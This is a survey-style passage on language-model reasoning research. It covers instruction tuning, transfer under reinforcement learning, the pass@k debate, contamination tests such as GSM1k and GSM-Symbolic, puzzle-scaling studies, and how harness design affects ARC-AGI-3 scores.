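Instruction tuning can also work in smaller models, such as T0, which has 11 billion parameters. Sanh, Webson and colleagues (2021), in *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, trained T0 on a similar collection of datasets and held out four kinds of task: judging whether one sentence follows from another, working out what a pronoun refers to, completing sentences, and telling apart the senses of a word. T0 matched or beat GPT-3 on 9 of the 11 held-out datasets at a sixteenth of its size. Even a version with 3 billion parameters improved on held-out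 tasks.

Sanh and colleagues offered two explanations for the disagreement with FLAN. Their model, T0, began pretraining by filling in missing words using the text on both sides, which often works better than next-token prediction for models that are later fine-tuned. Their instructions were also more varied. One asks the model to imagine running a question-and-answer website and deciding whether to merge two posts. Training on more instructions per dataset improved T0's scores on held-out tasks, but had made almost no difference to FLAN.

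T0 was also trained on more text than GPT-3, about 1.1 trillion tokens compared with 300 billion. Its pretraining still took at most a quarter of GPT-3's compute by the $6ND$ rule. A smaller model with more text and training on suitable tasks could therefore replace a much larger one on these tasks, which fits the later finding that GPT-3 was trained on too little text for its size.

GPT-3's scores also depended heavily on how the prompt was worded. Sanh and colleagues tested it with ten prompts for RTE, a task with two possible answers. GPT-3 scored 58.8% with the prompt from its developers' paper and close to chance with the other nine. T0's reported scores are medians over many prompts, so the choice of prompt did not favour T0 in the comparison.

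Google later trained Flan-PaLM on more tasks, with more parameters and with worked reasoning steps. As described earlier, its 8-billion-parameter version learned "foo" and "bar" labels from examples better than the base model did, so instruction tuning does not always harm models of that size. FLAN's size threshold seems specific to its model family and instructions.

### Held-out tasks in pretraining text

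A task that researchers hold out of instruction tuning may still occur in the pretraining text. Sanh and colleagues point to websites that list trivia questions with their answers, which are in effect training data for question answering. They checked that the test data for their held-out tasks had not leaked into T0's pretraining text. Such a check cannot show that the model never practised the task in pretraining, because any page that argues from a premise to a conclusion gives some practice in judging whether one statement follows from another.

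The experiments therefore show that tuning caused the gain, but not that the model learned the held-out task from the other tasks. It may have learned to tell from an instruction which of its existing abilities to use. T0's poor result on HellaSwag, where the model picks the best of four endings for a passage, suggests that this matters a great deal. T0 scored 34% with an instruction and 58% when the researchers removed the instruction and let it continue the text, so it already had an ability that it didn't use when given the instruction.

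### Transfer between domains in reinforcement learning

Researchers have also tested whether the benefits of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards transfer between kinds of task, for instance from puzzles to algebra.

Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025) built *Reasoning Gym*, a set of more than 100 programs that generate problems and check the answers. They trained Qwen2.5 3B on one category of problem at a time and tested it on others. The table gives accuracy in per cent for some pairs of training and test categories.

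| Trained on | Tested on | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms | Algebra | 23.8 | 52.9 |
| Algorithms | Geometry | 0.8 | 23.2 |
| Games | Algebra | 23.8 | 45.6 |
| Logic | Pattern recognition and similar tasks | 11.6 | 24.9 |
| Algebra | Games | 8.4 | 9.2 |
| Logic | Games | 8.4 | 7.6 |
| Algebra | ARC (grid puzzles with a hidden rule) | 6.5 | 4.2 |

Some of these gains are very large for a model that had no practice in the tested category. Part of the improvement could come from learning to format answers, since the reward also included points for format. The table counts only correct answers, but a scoring program can miss a correct answer in the wrong format, and the starting score of 0.8% in geometry is low enough to suggest this may have happened.

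The models improved less on tests from outside the library. After training on algebra, arithmetic and geometry, Qwen2.5 3B rose from 48.5% to 58.2% on MATH, a set of competition problems, while Meta's Llama 3.2 3B rose only from 45.1% to 46.2%. On GSM8K both gained half a point, well within the margin of error.

Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, made a broader comparison by training the 7- and 32-billion-parameter base versions of Qwen2.5 on problems from six domains: mathematics, code, science, logic, simulation (predicting what a program will output, or which input it received) and questions about tables. Each run used 3,000 problems from one domain. Scores in mathematics, code and science usually rose even when the training problems came from another domain. Scores in logic, simulation and tables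 rose little unless the training problems came from the same domain. The pattern was much the same at both model sizes.

A larger base model did not make mathematical training transfer any better to zebra puzzles, logic puzzles in which the solver uses a list of clues to work out, say, who lives in which house. Other teams had trained the same Qwen2.5 base models as Cheng and colleagues, but mainly on mathematics, and those models scored about 1% on the puzzles at both 7 and 32 billion parameters. Cheng and colleagues' models, trained on all six domains with zebra puzzles among the training problems, scored 39% and 45% respectively.

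Cheng and colleagues suspect that Qwen improves easily at mathematics, code and science because its pretraining data contained so much of them, and that almost any further training brings that knowledge out. The difficulty of the tests could also explain the pattern. Even within mathematics and code, training on other domains raised scores much more on easy tests than on hard ones, and hardly at all on the tests with the lowest starting scores. If the logic tests are simply harder, training on other domains would probably do little for them, whatever the pretraining data contained.

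The difficulty of the practice problems also matters. After training on harder mathematics problems, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 21.7% on the AIME competition, compared with 15.8% after training on an unfiltered mixture. On HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises, it scored lower after training on the harder problems, at 73.1% compared with 82.3%.

Studies from 2026 differ on which training domains most improve performance in other domains. *Transferability for General Reasoning* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also used six domains, with 1,000 problems from each. Training on tables raised simulation scores by 14.6 points, while training on mathematics raised them by only 5.0. Mathematics, the domain developers rely on most, was among the least useful for improving performance in other domains.

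By contrast, *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) ranks mathematics as the strongest of four training domains. Training on it helped in all three other domains, by as much as 25.9 points in general reasoning. Models trained on one domain and tested on another improved on the base model in nine of 12 cases, and the worst result was a loss of 4 points from training on the database language SQL and testing on mathematics. These figures are changes in the accuracy that can be mathematically guaranteed, not in measured accuracy. The test domains also differ from those of Yang and colleagues, and how well mathematics transfers evidently depends on the test domain.

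Yang and colleagues also describe when transfer should occur. A training step on domain A moves the weights against the gradient $g_A$, the direction in which the loss on A rises fastest. For a small step of size $\eta$, the loss on another domain B becomes

$$L_B(\theta - \eta g_A) \approx L_B(\theta) - \eta\, g_A \cdot g_B,$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights and the "loss" is whatever quantity the training reduces. If the two gradients point in similar directions, practice on A improves B. If they are at right angles it does nothing, and if they point in opposite directions it does harm. Yang and colleagues used this alignment to choose which domain to practise next, and improved average accuracy by 1.6 to 2.8 points over other schedules.

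The product $g_A \cdot g_B$ is the same in either order, so a single small step on A helps B exactly as much as a step on B helps A. Since the measured transfer is often lopsided, the difference must build up over many steps or come from how test scores depend on loss. Both six-domain studies also found that training on a simple mixture of domains did about as well as training on the tested domain, or beat training on any single one. A developer who wants a model to be good at many things can train it on all of them rather than rely on transfer.

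### Open-ended tasks and supervised training

Developers also use reinforcement learning for conversation, where no program can check the answer. They train a separate network, the reward model, on people's preferences between responses and use its scores as the reward. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of reward on the base version of Qwen3 4B, with 5,000 training prompts in every run. They also tested supervised fine-tuning on 5,000 worked solutions or conversations. The table gives scores in per cent.

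| Training | MATH500 | HumanEval | AlpacaEval 2 (conversation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 |
| Supervised, mathematics | 65.8 | 62.2 | 5.2 |
| Supervised, conversation | 46.2 | 64.6 | 2.6 |
| Reinforcement, mathematics, checked answers | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 |
| Reinforcement, mathematics, reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 |
| Reinforcement, conversation, reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 |

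Reinforcement learning on conversation improved performance in mathematics about as much as reinforcement learning on mathematics did, even though the reward model was never given a correct answer. Training on mathematics also improved conversation considerably, but left it far below the level reached by training on conversation. Yin and colleagues attribute the gains in mathematics to better reasoning. On MATH500, the share of answers with faulty reasoning fell from 26.6% to about 20%. Before training, only 1.8% of answers had correct reasoning but bad formatting.

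Supervised fine-tuning did much worse than reinforcement learning. It lowered scores on MATH500 even when the training examples were mathematics, and the model trained on conversations lost 25 points. But the amount of training differed, even though both methods used the same number of prompts. The supervised models went through their 5,000 examples three times, while each reinforcement learning run learned from about 61,000 of the model's own answers.

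Other scores complicate the comparison further. On the very hard AIME problems, the model given supervised training on mathematics scored 14.8%, slightly above the 14.3% achieved with reinforcement learning. The same model scored only 10.1% on GPQA, a science test with four options per question, where guessing would give 25%, so it must often have failed to give a valid answer.

One likely reason for the difference is that supervised training makes a model imitate text it would not have written itself, which can disturb abilities unrelated to the training task. Reinforcement learning adjusts the probabilities of the model's own answers, so the model changes less. Supervised training can still work very well with enough good examples, as the distilled versions of R1 showed.

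### Training on one example, or with random rewards

If practice on conversation improves a model's mathematics, the choice of training problems may matter less than the training itself. Cheng and colleagues review several results from 2025 that support this suspicion. Wang and colleagues (2025) found that reinforcement learning on a single example could significantly improve reasoning. One problem cannot teach a model much mathematics, so the model must already have had most of the knowledge.

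Shao and colleagues (2025) rewarded models at random, or for answers known to be wrong, and mathematics scores still improved. Agarwal and colleagues (2025) used no answers and trained models only to be more certain of their predictions, which also improved scores. All of these effects were strong in Qwen models and much weaker in other families.

Random rewards carry no information about which answers are right. A higher score after reinforcement learning is therefore weak evidence that a model learned anything from the rewards, at least for Qwen models tested on mathematics. The same doubt applies to transfer, because most of the experiments above used Qwen. When training on puzzles raises algebra scores, the puzzles may have taught the model something useful, or almost any training might have had the same effect. Repeating the experiment with random rewards, or with a second model family,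 would help distinguish these explanations. The choice of model can matter a lot. In Reasoning Gym, Qwen gained 9.7 points on MATH and Llama gained 1.1.

However, random rewards are unlikely to explain every gain. Models trained on mathematics for a long time still failed at zebra puzzles, and only training on those puzzles helped.

### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

The one-example results raise a more general question. Reinforcement learning may teach a model to solve new problems, or it may only make the model more reliable on problems it could already solve now and then. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this by giving models many attempts at each problem. They used a score called pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. If a single attempt succeeds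 with probability $p$, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k.$$

Suppose a test has two problems. The base model solves problem A in 30% of attempts and problem B in 2%. After training, it solves A in 90% of attempts and never solves B.

| Attempts | Base model: A, B, average | Trained model: A, B, average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30%, 2%, 16% | 90%, 0%, 45% |
| 10 | 97%, 18%, 58% | 100%, 0%, 50% |
| 128 | 100%, 92%, 96% | 100%, 0%, 50% |

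The trained model looks almost three times as good as the base model when each gets one attempt, but the base model does better when each gets ten, because training made the model reliable on A but worse on B.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and in Llama 3.1 8B, on every mathematics test they used. The trained models scored higher with a single attempt, but the base models overtook them within tens or hundreds of attempts. On one test, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at 128 attempts. As training continued, accuracy on single attempts rose, but the number of problems the model could solve at all fell. The base models also already assigned a reasonable probability to the trained models' solutions. Distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's solutions, did extend the range of problems the model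 could solve.

Lucky guesses are a serious concern with so many attempts. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to problems that a model solved in under 5% of attempts. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems. On AIME, it had one for 5 of 6, excluding a seventh problem that the researchers could not judge. Few of the successes were guesses, though the AIME sample was small. Programming tests, where guessing is almost impossible, gave similar results.

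Part of the trained models' advantage on single attempts may also be superficial. The base models received no examples in their prompts and often wrote nonsense or used the wrong format, and training quickly corrects both problems.

Cheng and colleagues repeated the test with their own models and got mixed results. On AIME, the 7-billion-parameter base model matched its trained version at 64 attempts, as Yue and colleagues would have predicted, but the 32-billion-parameter base model never caught up. On zebra puzzles, the trained models stayed ahead at both sizes. Training had also made the models' answers less varied, so repeated attempts helped less. When Cheng and colleagues made the sampling more random, the trained models solved more problems over many attempts. Pass@k therefore depends partly on the sampling settings, and they advise against treating it as a strict limit on what a model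 can do.

The amount of training may matter too. In ProRL, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained models with reinforcement learning for much longer than usual. According to Cheng and colleagues, the trained models found strategies that the base models did not produce even in a very large number of attempts, especially in domains where the base model was weak. Most of the evidence on both sides comes from models with at most 32 billion parameters and training runs far smaller than those of the leading developers, so it may not apply to the largest models.

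*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) gives one reason why standard training seldom takes a model beyond the abilities of its base model. Standard training compares several attempts at the same problem, so the model learns nothing when all of them fail. If the model solves a problem 1% of the time, a group of 16 attempts has a 15% chance of containing at least one success. At a success rate of 0.1%, the chance is 1.6%. The model therefore learns little or nothing from the hardest problems, which are the ones that would require new ways of reasoning.

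A curriculum gets around this by starting with easier problems. Stojanovski and colleagues tried one on spelling words backwards, a task GPT-3 failed at every size. They trained Qwen2.5 3B on three-letter words first and moved on to longer ones whenever its performance passed 70%. The model learned faster than it did when trained on words of mixed length, and ended up better even on the longest words.

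Curricula also show why the two sides can disagree about similar facts. Suppose training on short problems raises the chance of getting each step right from 70% to 95%. Success on a five-step problem then rises from 17% to 77%. The base model would almost certainly solve that problem at least once in 1,024 attempts, so by the test that Yue and colleagues used, it already had the ability. Success on a 30-step problem rises from about 1 in 44,000 to 21%, and the base model would have only a 2% chance of solving it in 1,024 attempts. By the same test, the ability looks new, even though training improved each step by the same amount.

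*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) describes a similar division between researchers who think the training only brings out latent skills and others who think it can create new skills by combining old ones. A review, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), concludes that the effect depends on how close a task is to the limit of what the base model can do. Training makes the model more reliable on tasks it can already do, and may produce new behaviour on tasks near the limit.

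*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) describes the contribution of reinforcement learning in its subtitle as "a few decisions the base model would not make". This is compatible with the finding that trained models' solutions already had some probability in the base model. A model that gives the right next token a 5% chance will usually choose a different one. If a solution depends on four such choices, the base model gets all of them right about once in 160,000 attempts. Training that changes only those four tokens can therefore turn a problem the model almost never solves into one it solves every time.

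## Tests designed to rule out memorisation

A model may score highly partly because the test questions were in its training data, a problem known as contamination. Researchers can search the training data for the test questions or write new ones that could not have been in it.

### Searching the training text

GPT-3's developers meant to delete every test question from its training text, but a bug left some in, and retraining the model would have cost too much. To estimate the effect on GPT-3's scores, they flagged any question that shared a run of 13 words with the training text, then compared the model's score on the remaining "clean" questions with its score on the whole test.

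"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" flagged test questions that overlapped with GPT-3's training text and scored the model separately on the remaining, "clean" questions. On a quarter of the tests, more than half of the questions were flagged. Scores on the clean questions were usually about the same as on the whole test, partly because overlap is often harmless. On three reading tests, over 90% of the questions were flagged, but in every case inspected, the training text contained only the passage, not the question or its answer. On PIQA, a test of everyday physics, GPT-3 did 3 points worse on the clean questions. A model one twenty-fifth the size, which can memorise much less, showed a similar drop, so the flagged questions may simply have been easier.

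Searches for 13-word matches between test questions and training text also miss a lot. If someone posts a test question online with every thirteenth word changed, no run of 13 words matches. The search would also miss a translation or a worked solution to a nearly identical problem. Outsiders cannot run the search when a developer keeps the training text secret.

### Newly written questions

Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, avoided the search by paying people to write a new version of GSM8K, the set of grade-school word problems. The writers saw three GSM8K problems at a time and wrote original ones that took the same number of steps, without help from any language model. In one new problem, a street performer breaks three guitar strings a week, at $3 each, and the solver must work out what he spends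 on strings in a year ($468). The researchers discarded any problem on which a second person got a different answer. They called the remaining 1,205 problems GSM1k and did not publish them at the time.

The comparison only works if the new problems are as hard as the old ones. People asked to pick the one new problem out of five were right 22% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.1 old problems or 4.4 new ones, so the new set may be slightly easier.

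The table gives accuracy in per cent for some of the models. The last column shows how accuracy changed when the researchers used a prompt whose worked examples did not come from GSM8K.

| Model | GSM8K | GSM1k | Change | Change, other prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi 6B Chat | 43.7 | 35.7 | −8.0 | −5.8 |
| Math-Shepherd (Mistral 7B) | 82.6 | 75.4 | −7.2 | −7.4 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 75.2 | 69.0 | −6.2 | −2.3 |
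| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 91.4 | 90.0 | −1.4 | −0.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (April 2024) | 89.7 | 89.2 | −0.5 | −3.5 |
| GPT-4o | 93.1 | 92.9 | −0.2 | +1.2 |
| Mistral Large | 85.3 | 85.4 | +0.1 | +1.7 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 80.2 | 82.4 | +2.2 | +0.6 |

For a model that scores around 75%, chance alone can easily produce a difference of 3 points, but the larger drops are too large to explain this way. Even Math-Shepherd, which had one of the largest drops, kept more than 90% of its score on problems it could not have seen. Recall of particular answers therefore explains only a small part of these scores.

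Llama 3's score fell much less at 70 billion parameters than at 8 billion, and the Xwin-Math models showed a similar difference. Meta's CodeLlama models showed no clear trend with size. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model that showed no sign of an inflated score. Zhang and colleagues thought it unlikely that the company had kept test questions out of the training data for that model alone. They suspected that strong models learn to solve such problems in general, so having seen some of the questions makes little difference.

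Leaked questions explain only part of the drops. Zhang and colleagues measured the probability each model assigned to the text of GSM8K's test questions, which should be higher if the model was trained on them. Scores tended to drop more for models that assigned higher probabilities, but the relationship was loose. The Llemma models are known to have been trained on a few GSM8K questions, yet their scores hardly dropped. Math-Shepherd's score dropped a lot, although the probability it assigned to the text was not especially high. It was trained against a reward model, which may have passed on information about the correct solutions. Developers can also inflate a score by training on similar problems, or by releasing whichever version of a model does best on the test.

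### Altered questions and irrelevant details

A model might solve new problems in a familiar style by applying memorised solution patterns. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) tested for this by turning 100 GSM8K questions into templates and filling each with 50 different sets of names and numbers.

GSM-Symbolic also includes longer versions of its problems. In one problem, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first 10 minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, so a 60-minute call costs $31. A harder version lowers the price again to $0.30 a minute after 25 minutes and takes 25% off any bill over $10, so the same call costs $18.

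The best-known change in GSM-Symbolic adds an irrelevant detail to a maths word problem. In one example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but Llama 3 8B and OpenAI's o1-mini both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

| Model | Original 100 | New names and numbers | Two extra clauses | Irrelevant detail |
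|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B (tuned) | 46.0 | 40.1 | 4.5 | 15.7 |
| Gemma 2 9B (tuned) | 87.0 | 79.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| Gemma 2 27B (tuned) | 92.0 | 88.3 | 63.4 | 30.0 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 74.0 | 74.6 | 28.3 | 18.6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 95.0 | 91.7 | 72.4 | 54.1 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

(Some entries in the full results are probably mistakes. The base and tuned versions of Gemma 7B scored 50% and 33% on the original questions, yet have identical scores on four of the five altered sets.)

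Changing only the names and numbers made little difference to scores. Mirzadeh and colleagues found that 21 of their 25 models did better on the original questions than on a typical altered set, and took this as a hint of contamination. Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025) objected that this comparison did not account for uncertainty in the original scores. With only 100 questions, a score of 87% has a standard error of 3.4 points, so even the 8-point drop of the 9-billion-parameter Gemma is not clearly larger than chance would produce. Mirzadeh and colleagues replied that the drops are not statistically significant under those assumptions, but they rejected the assumptions. They argued that someone who understands a problem would not get it right with one set of names and wrong with another, so there should be no random variation to allow for.

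That fairly describes a perfect reasoner, but most people make slips on problems they understand. The dispute is also about the least striking result. Chance cannot explain a fall from 79% to 22% when the researchers added one irrelevant detail.

Recall also cannot explain the answer of 185 to the problem about Oliver's kiwis. No training text would give that answer, so the models must have worked it out. They did every necessary step correctly but added one that was not needed. They had apparently learned that every number in a school problem has a use, which is nearly always true. Showing them eight worked examples of the same problem without the extra detail did not generally help, although a few weaker models improved a good deal. Some of the test's other problems are less clear. One asks how much more some loaves cost than some muffins "if we plan to donate" a few of each, and a reasonable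 reader might think the donation matters.

Larger Gemma models solved more problems both with and without irrelevant details, but they were no better at ignoring them. The 2-billion-parameter model kept 39% of its score when the researchers added the details, the 9-billion one 28% and the 27-billion one 34%. GPT-4o kept 66% and o1-preview 83%. OpenAI had trained o1-preview to reason at length, and it was also the only model in the table whose score did not fall when the problems had the two extra clauses. Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that language models imitate reasoning steps from their training data rather than reason formally, but o1-preview's results already fitted that conclusion poorly.

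### Familiar tasks under changed rules

Another way to separate a general skill from a practised one is to keep the task and change a rule. Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) did this in *Reasoning or Reciting?* with 11 tasks, including arithmetic, programming and chess. In one, the model had to add two-digit numbers in base 9, where the digits stop at 8 and a column carries when it reaches nine. When adding 27 and 62, the units add up to nine, so one writes 0 and carries 1. With the carried 1, the next column also adds up to nine, so the answer is 100, whereas in base 10 it would be 89.

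Wu and colleagues tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude and PaLM 2. The models usually did better than chance under the changed rules but much worse than under the usual ones. To check that the models had understood the change, the researchers also asked them simpler questions, such as which number comes next in the new base.

People would also slow down in base 9, so a drop in performance does not by itself show that a model lacks the general method. A more telling result is that the models did better in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in bases 9 and 11, which are rarely used, even though the procedure for adding is the same in all four. The models had therefore learned something that carries over to unfamiliar bases, but how well they could use it depended on how much they had seen of each base in training.

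### Multiplication and puzzles of rising difficulty

Longer problems offer another test, because a model that has learned the general method should be able to keep applying it. Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) tested this with multiplication in *Faith and Fate*. GPT-4 was right 59% of the time when multiplying two three-digit numbers, but hardly ever when multiplying two four-digit numbers. After they fine-tuned GPT-3 on smaller multiplication problems, it was nearly perfect on new problems of the same size but still failed on larger ones.

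Dziri and colleagues broke each calculation into a graph of single steps. As Mirzadeh and colleagues describe the result, whole sections of this graph appeared in the training data much more often when the model's answer was right than when it was wrong. This suggests models match familiar pieces of a calculation. But errors also build up in long calculations. Multiplying two three-digit numbers takes nine single-digit products, and multiplying two four-digit numbers takes 16, before any adding. Accuracy would therefore fall even if the model used the right method throughout.

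*The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, several of whom had worked on GSM-Symbolic, tested models trained to reason at length. It gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini four kinds of puzzle that could be made steadily harder. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Accuracy fell to zero beyond a certain size in every puzzle. Close to that size, the models also began to write less reasoning, although they had room for more. Giving them the solution method did not help.

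The length of the answer explains part of this. A tower of $n$ disks needs at least $2^n - 1$ moves, and the researchers counted an answer as right only if every move was legal and the puzzle was solved at the end. The table shows how often a model would succeed if it had the same probability of getting each move right.

| Disks | Moves | Solved if 99.9% of moves are right | Solved if 99.99% are right |
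|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 127 | 88% | 99% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% | 90% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 2% | 66% |
| 15 | 32,767 | 0% | 4% |

The accuracy of a model that follows the right method but occasionally slips would also collapse over a small range of sizes. The models could write at most about 64,000 tokens, and at ten tokens a move, a list of moves for 13 disks would exceed that.

In a reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Lawsen pointed to the output limit as a problem. He reported that models could write a short program that solves the tower with 15 disks, though such programs are common in textbooks and a model may well remember one. He also found a mistake in another puzzle, in which pairs of people must cross a river under rules about who may be left with whom. The puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, but the researchers had marked the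 models wrong for not finding one.

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues (2025) ran a corrected test in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*. When they used only river crossings that have a solution, models solved cases with more than 100 pairs. On the Tower of Hanoi, they had models produce the moves a few at a time so that the output limit no longer mattered, but the models still began to fail at around eight disks, which takes only 255 moves. The earlier river-crossing failures therefore came from an error in the test, while the weakness on the tower was real, at least in models from early 2025. Those models could not carry out a long procedure reliably, but this does not show whether they had only memorised short ones.

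### ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2

All the tests so far start from tasks that are common in training text. In 2019, the researcher François Chollet instead introduced the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1, in which every puzzle has its own rule. The solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out how the first grid in each pair becomes the second, and applies the rule to a new grid. In a simple puzzle, the second grid might keep only the largest shape from the first. The puzzles need no language or school knowledge, only basic ideas such as objects, symmetry and containment. Each puzzle deliberately gives few examples because Chollet proposed measuring intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills.

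The benchmark remained difficult for years. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the winner of a 2020 competition solved about 20% of the private puzzles with a program that tried combinations of hand-written operations. The best entry in 2024 raised the score to 53.5% by adjusting its network's weights on the examples in each puzzle before answering. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on the benchmark, gives that score as 55.5%.

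Larger base models made little difference. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that the latest base models still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026, and that the breakthrough came with OpenAI's o1 and o3, which reason at length before they answer. The gains on these puzzles therefore provide evidence about the effects of reinforcement learning and computation at answer time, but hardly any about the effect of pretraining scale.

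ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025, with puzzles that combine several rules. People take about five minutes to solve one, compared with 30 seconds for ARC-AGI-1. The winner of that year's competition scored 24% with a network of only 4 billion parameters, trained on artificial puzzles and then adjusted on each test puzzle.

Training a model on puzzles similar to those in a test makes its score harder to interpret. A developer can ask a model to invent thousands of such puzzles, solve them and check the answers, and then train it on the successful reasoning. After enough rounds, little in the real test is unfamiliar, even though the model has never seen any of its puzzles. *ARC-AGI-3* suggests that this has happened with leading models, by accident or design. In one test, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think received a grid of plain numbers, and its reasoning referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta.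 ARC uses those colours for these numbers, but the prompt mentioned neither the colours nor ARC.

### ARC-AGI-3

The foundation's third test, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. There are no instructions, so the player has to discover what the keys do and what counts as winning. One game is a maze with guards and moving patrols. Each game has several levels, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

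The designers tried to keep practice from helping. They rejected a new game if a program that solved both it and an existing game could be half the length of two separate programs. They published 25 easier games as a demonstration and kept 110 others private, with rules that overlap little with those of the public games. Leading models play 55 of the private games, called the "semi-private" set. The designers accepted a game only if at least two of ten ordinary people completed it on their first try.

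The score depends on how many actions the player needs. For a level that a strong human player finishes in $h$ actions and a model in $a$ actions, the model gets

$$S = \min\left(1.15,\ \frac{h}{a}\right)^2.$$

If the human needs 10 actions and the model needs 20, the model scores 25%. The test stops a model that takes more than about five times as many actions as people. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth one-fifteenth of the score and the last is worth a third, so a model that matches people on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores 40%.

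Because of these rules, a model can make some progress and still score very low. A model that finished only the first level of every game, using twice as many actions as a human, would score 1.7%. At release, the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.40%.

The claim that humans can solve 100% of the games means only that at least one person solved each game. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the published logs that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games.

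Scores then rose quickly. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8%, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16%. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The model scored 99.9% on the same games with a different harness, the program that shows a model each position and passes on its moves.

### Why one model had two scores

The harness determines what a model can remember. Models like Astra write private reasoning before each reply. With ARC Prize's Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes in its visible reply. If it infers on move 40 that blue blocks open doors but does not write this down, it has to infer this again on move 41. The Provider Adapter harness keeps the private reasoning from one move to the next and shortens the record when it grows too long, as OpenAI's own products do.

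The table gives Astra's scores on the semi-private games, with the cost of each run to the nearest thousand dollars, for some of the settings that control how much it reasons.

| Reasoning setting | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
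| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

When Astra kept its memory, it solved nearly everything at every setting, and at lower cost. The weights were the same with both harnesses, so the difference in results isn't evidence of what the model had learned in training. It mostly reflects how well Astra could work from notes alone.

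OpenAI had complained about this in July. It found that the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI changed both settings, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and Sol wrote only a sixth as much. A human player remembers both their earlier reasoning and their earlier moves, so the Provider Adapter is arguably the fairer comparison with people. The Standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies, because they all get the same treatment.

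TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the figures came from different harnesses. On the Standard harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra 62.7%. The improvement was large in either case, since Sol had scored only 38.3% even with its reasoning kept, and that was on the easier public games.

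Some harnesses do much more than preserve memory, and can contain so much human advice that their scores mainly measure the advice. When researchers built harnesses around three of the public games, one harness raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a version of a game that the researchers had not seen, but left it at 0% on another. The foundation has released a harness that gets 100% on the public games by replaying human moves. Strands Agents, which makes software for running AI agents, later reported that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% with its general-purpose harness, up from 30.16%. This is a vendor's claim about its own product, but it is in line with the jump that ARC Prize measured for Astra.

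### From a high score to general ability

Astra cannot have memorised solutions to private games, and random play hardly ever wins them. With the Provider Adapter and maximum reasoning, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Once a model understood a game, it usually played about as efficiently as a person, although ARC Prize had expected models to need many more actions even when they won. On the Standard harness, Astra played efficiently by keeping notes in a compact shorthand, invented for each game, that recorded where objects were, what each control did and which moves to make next.

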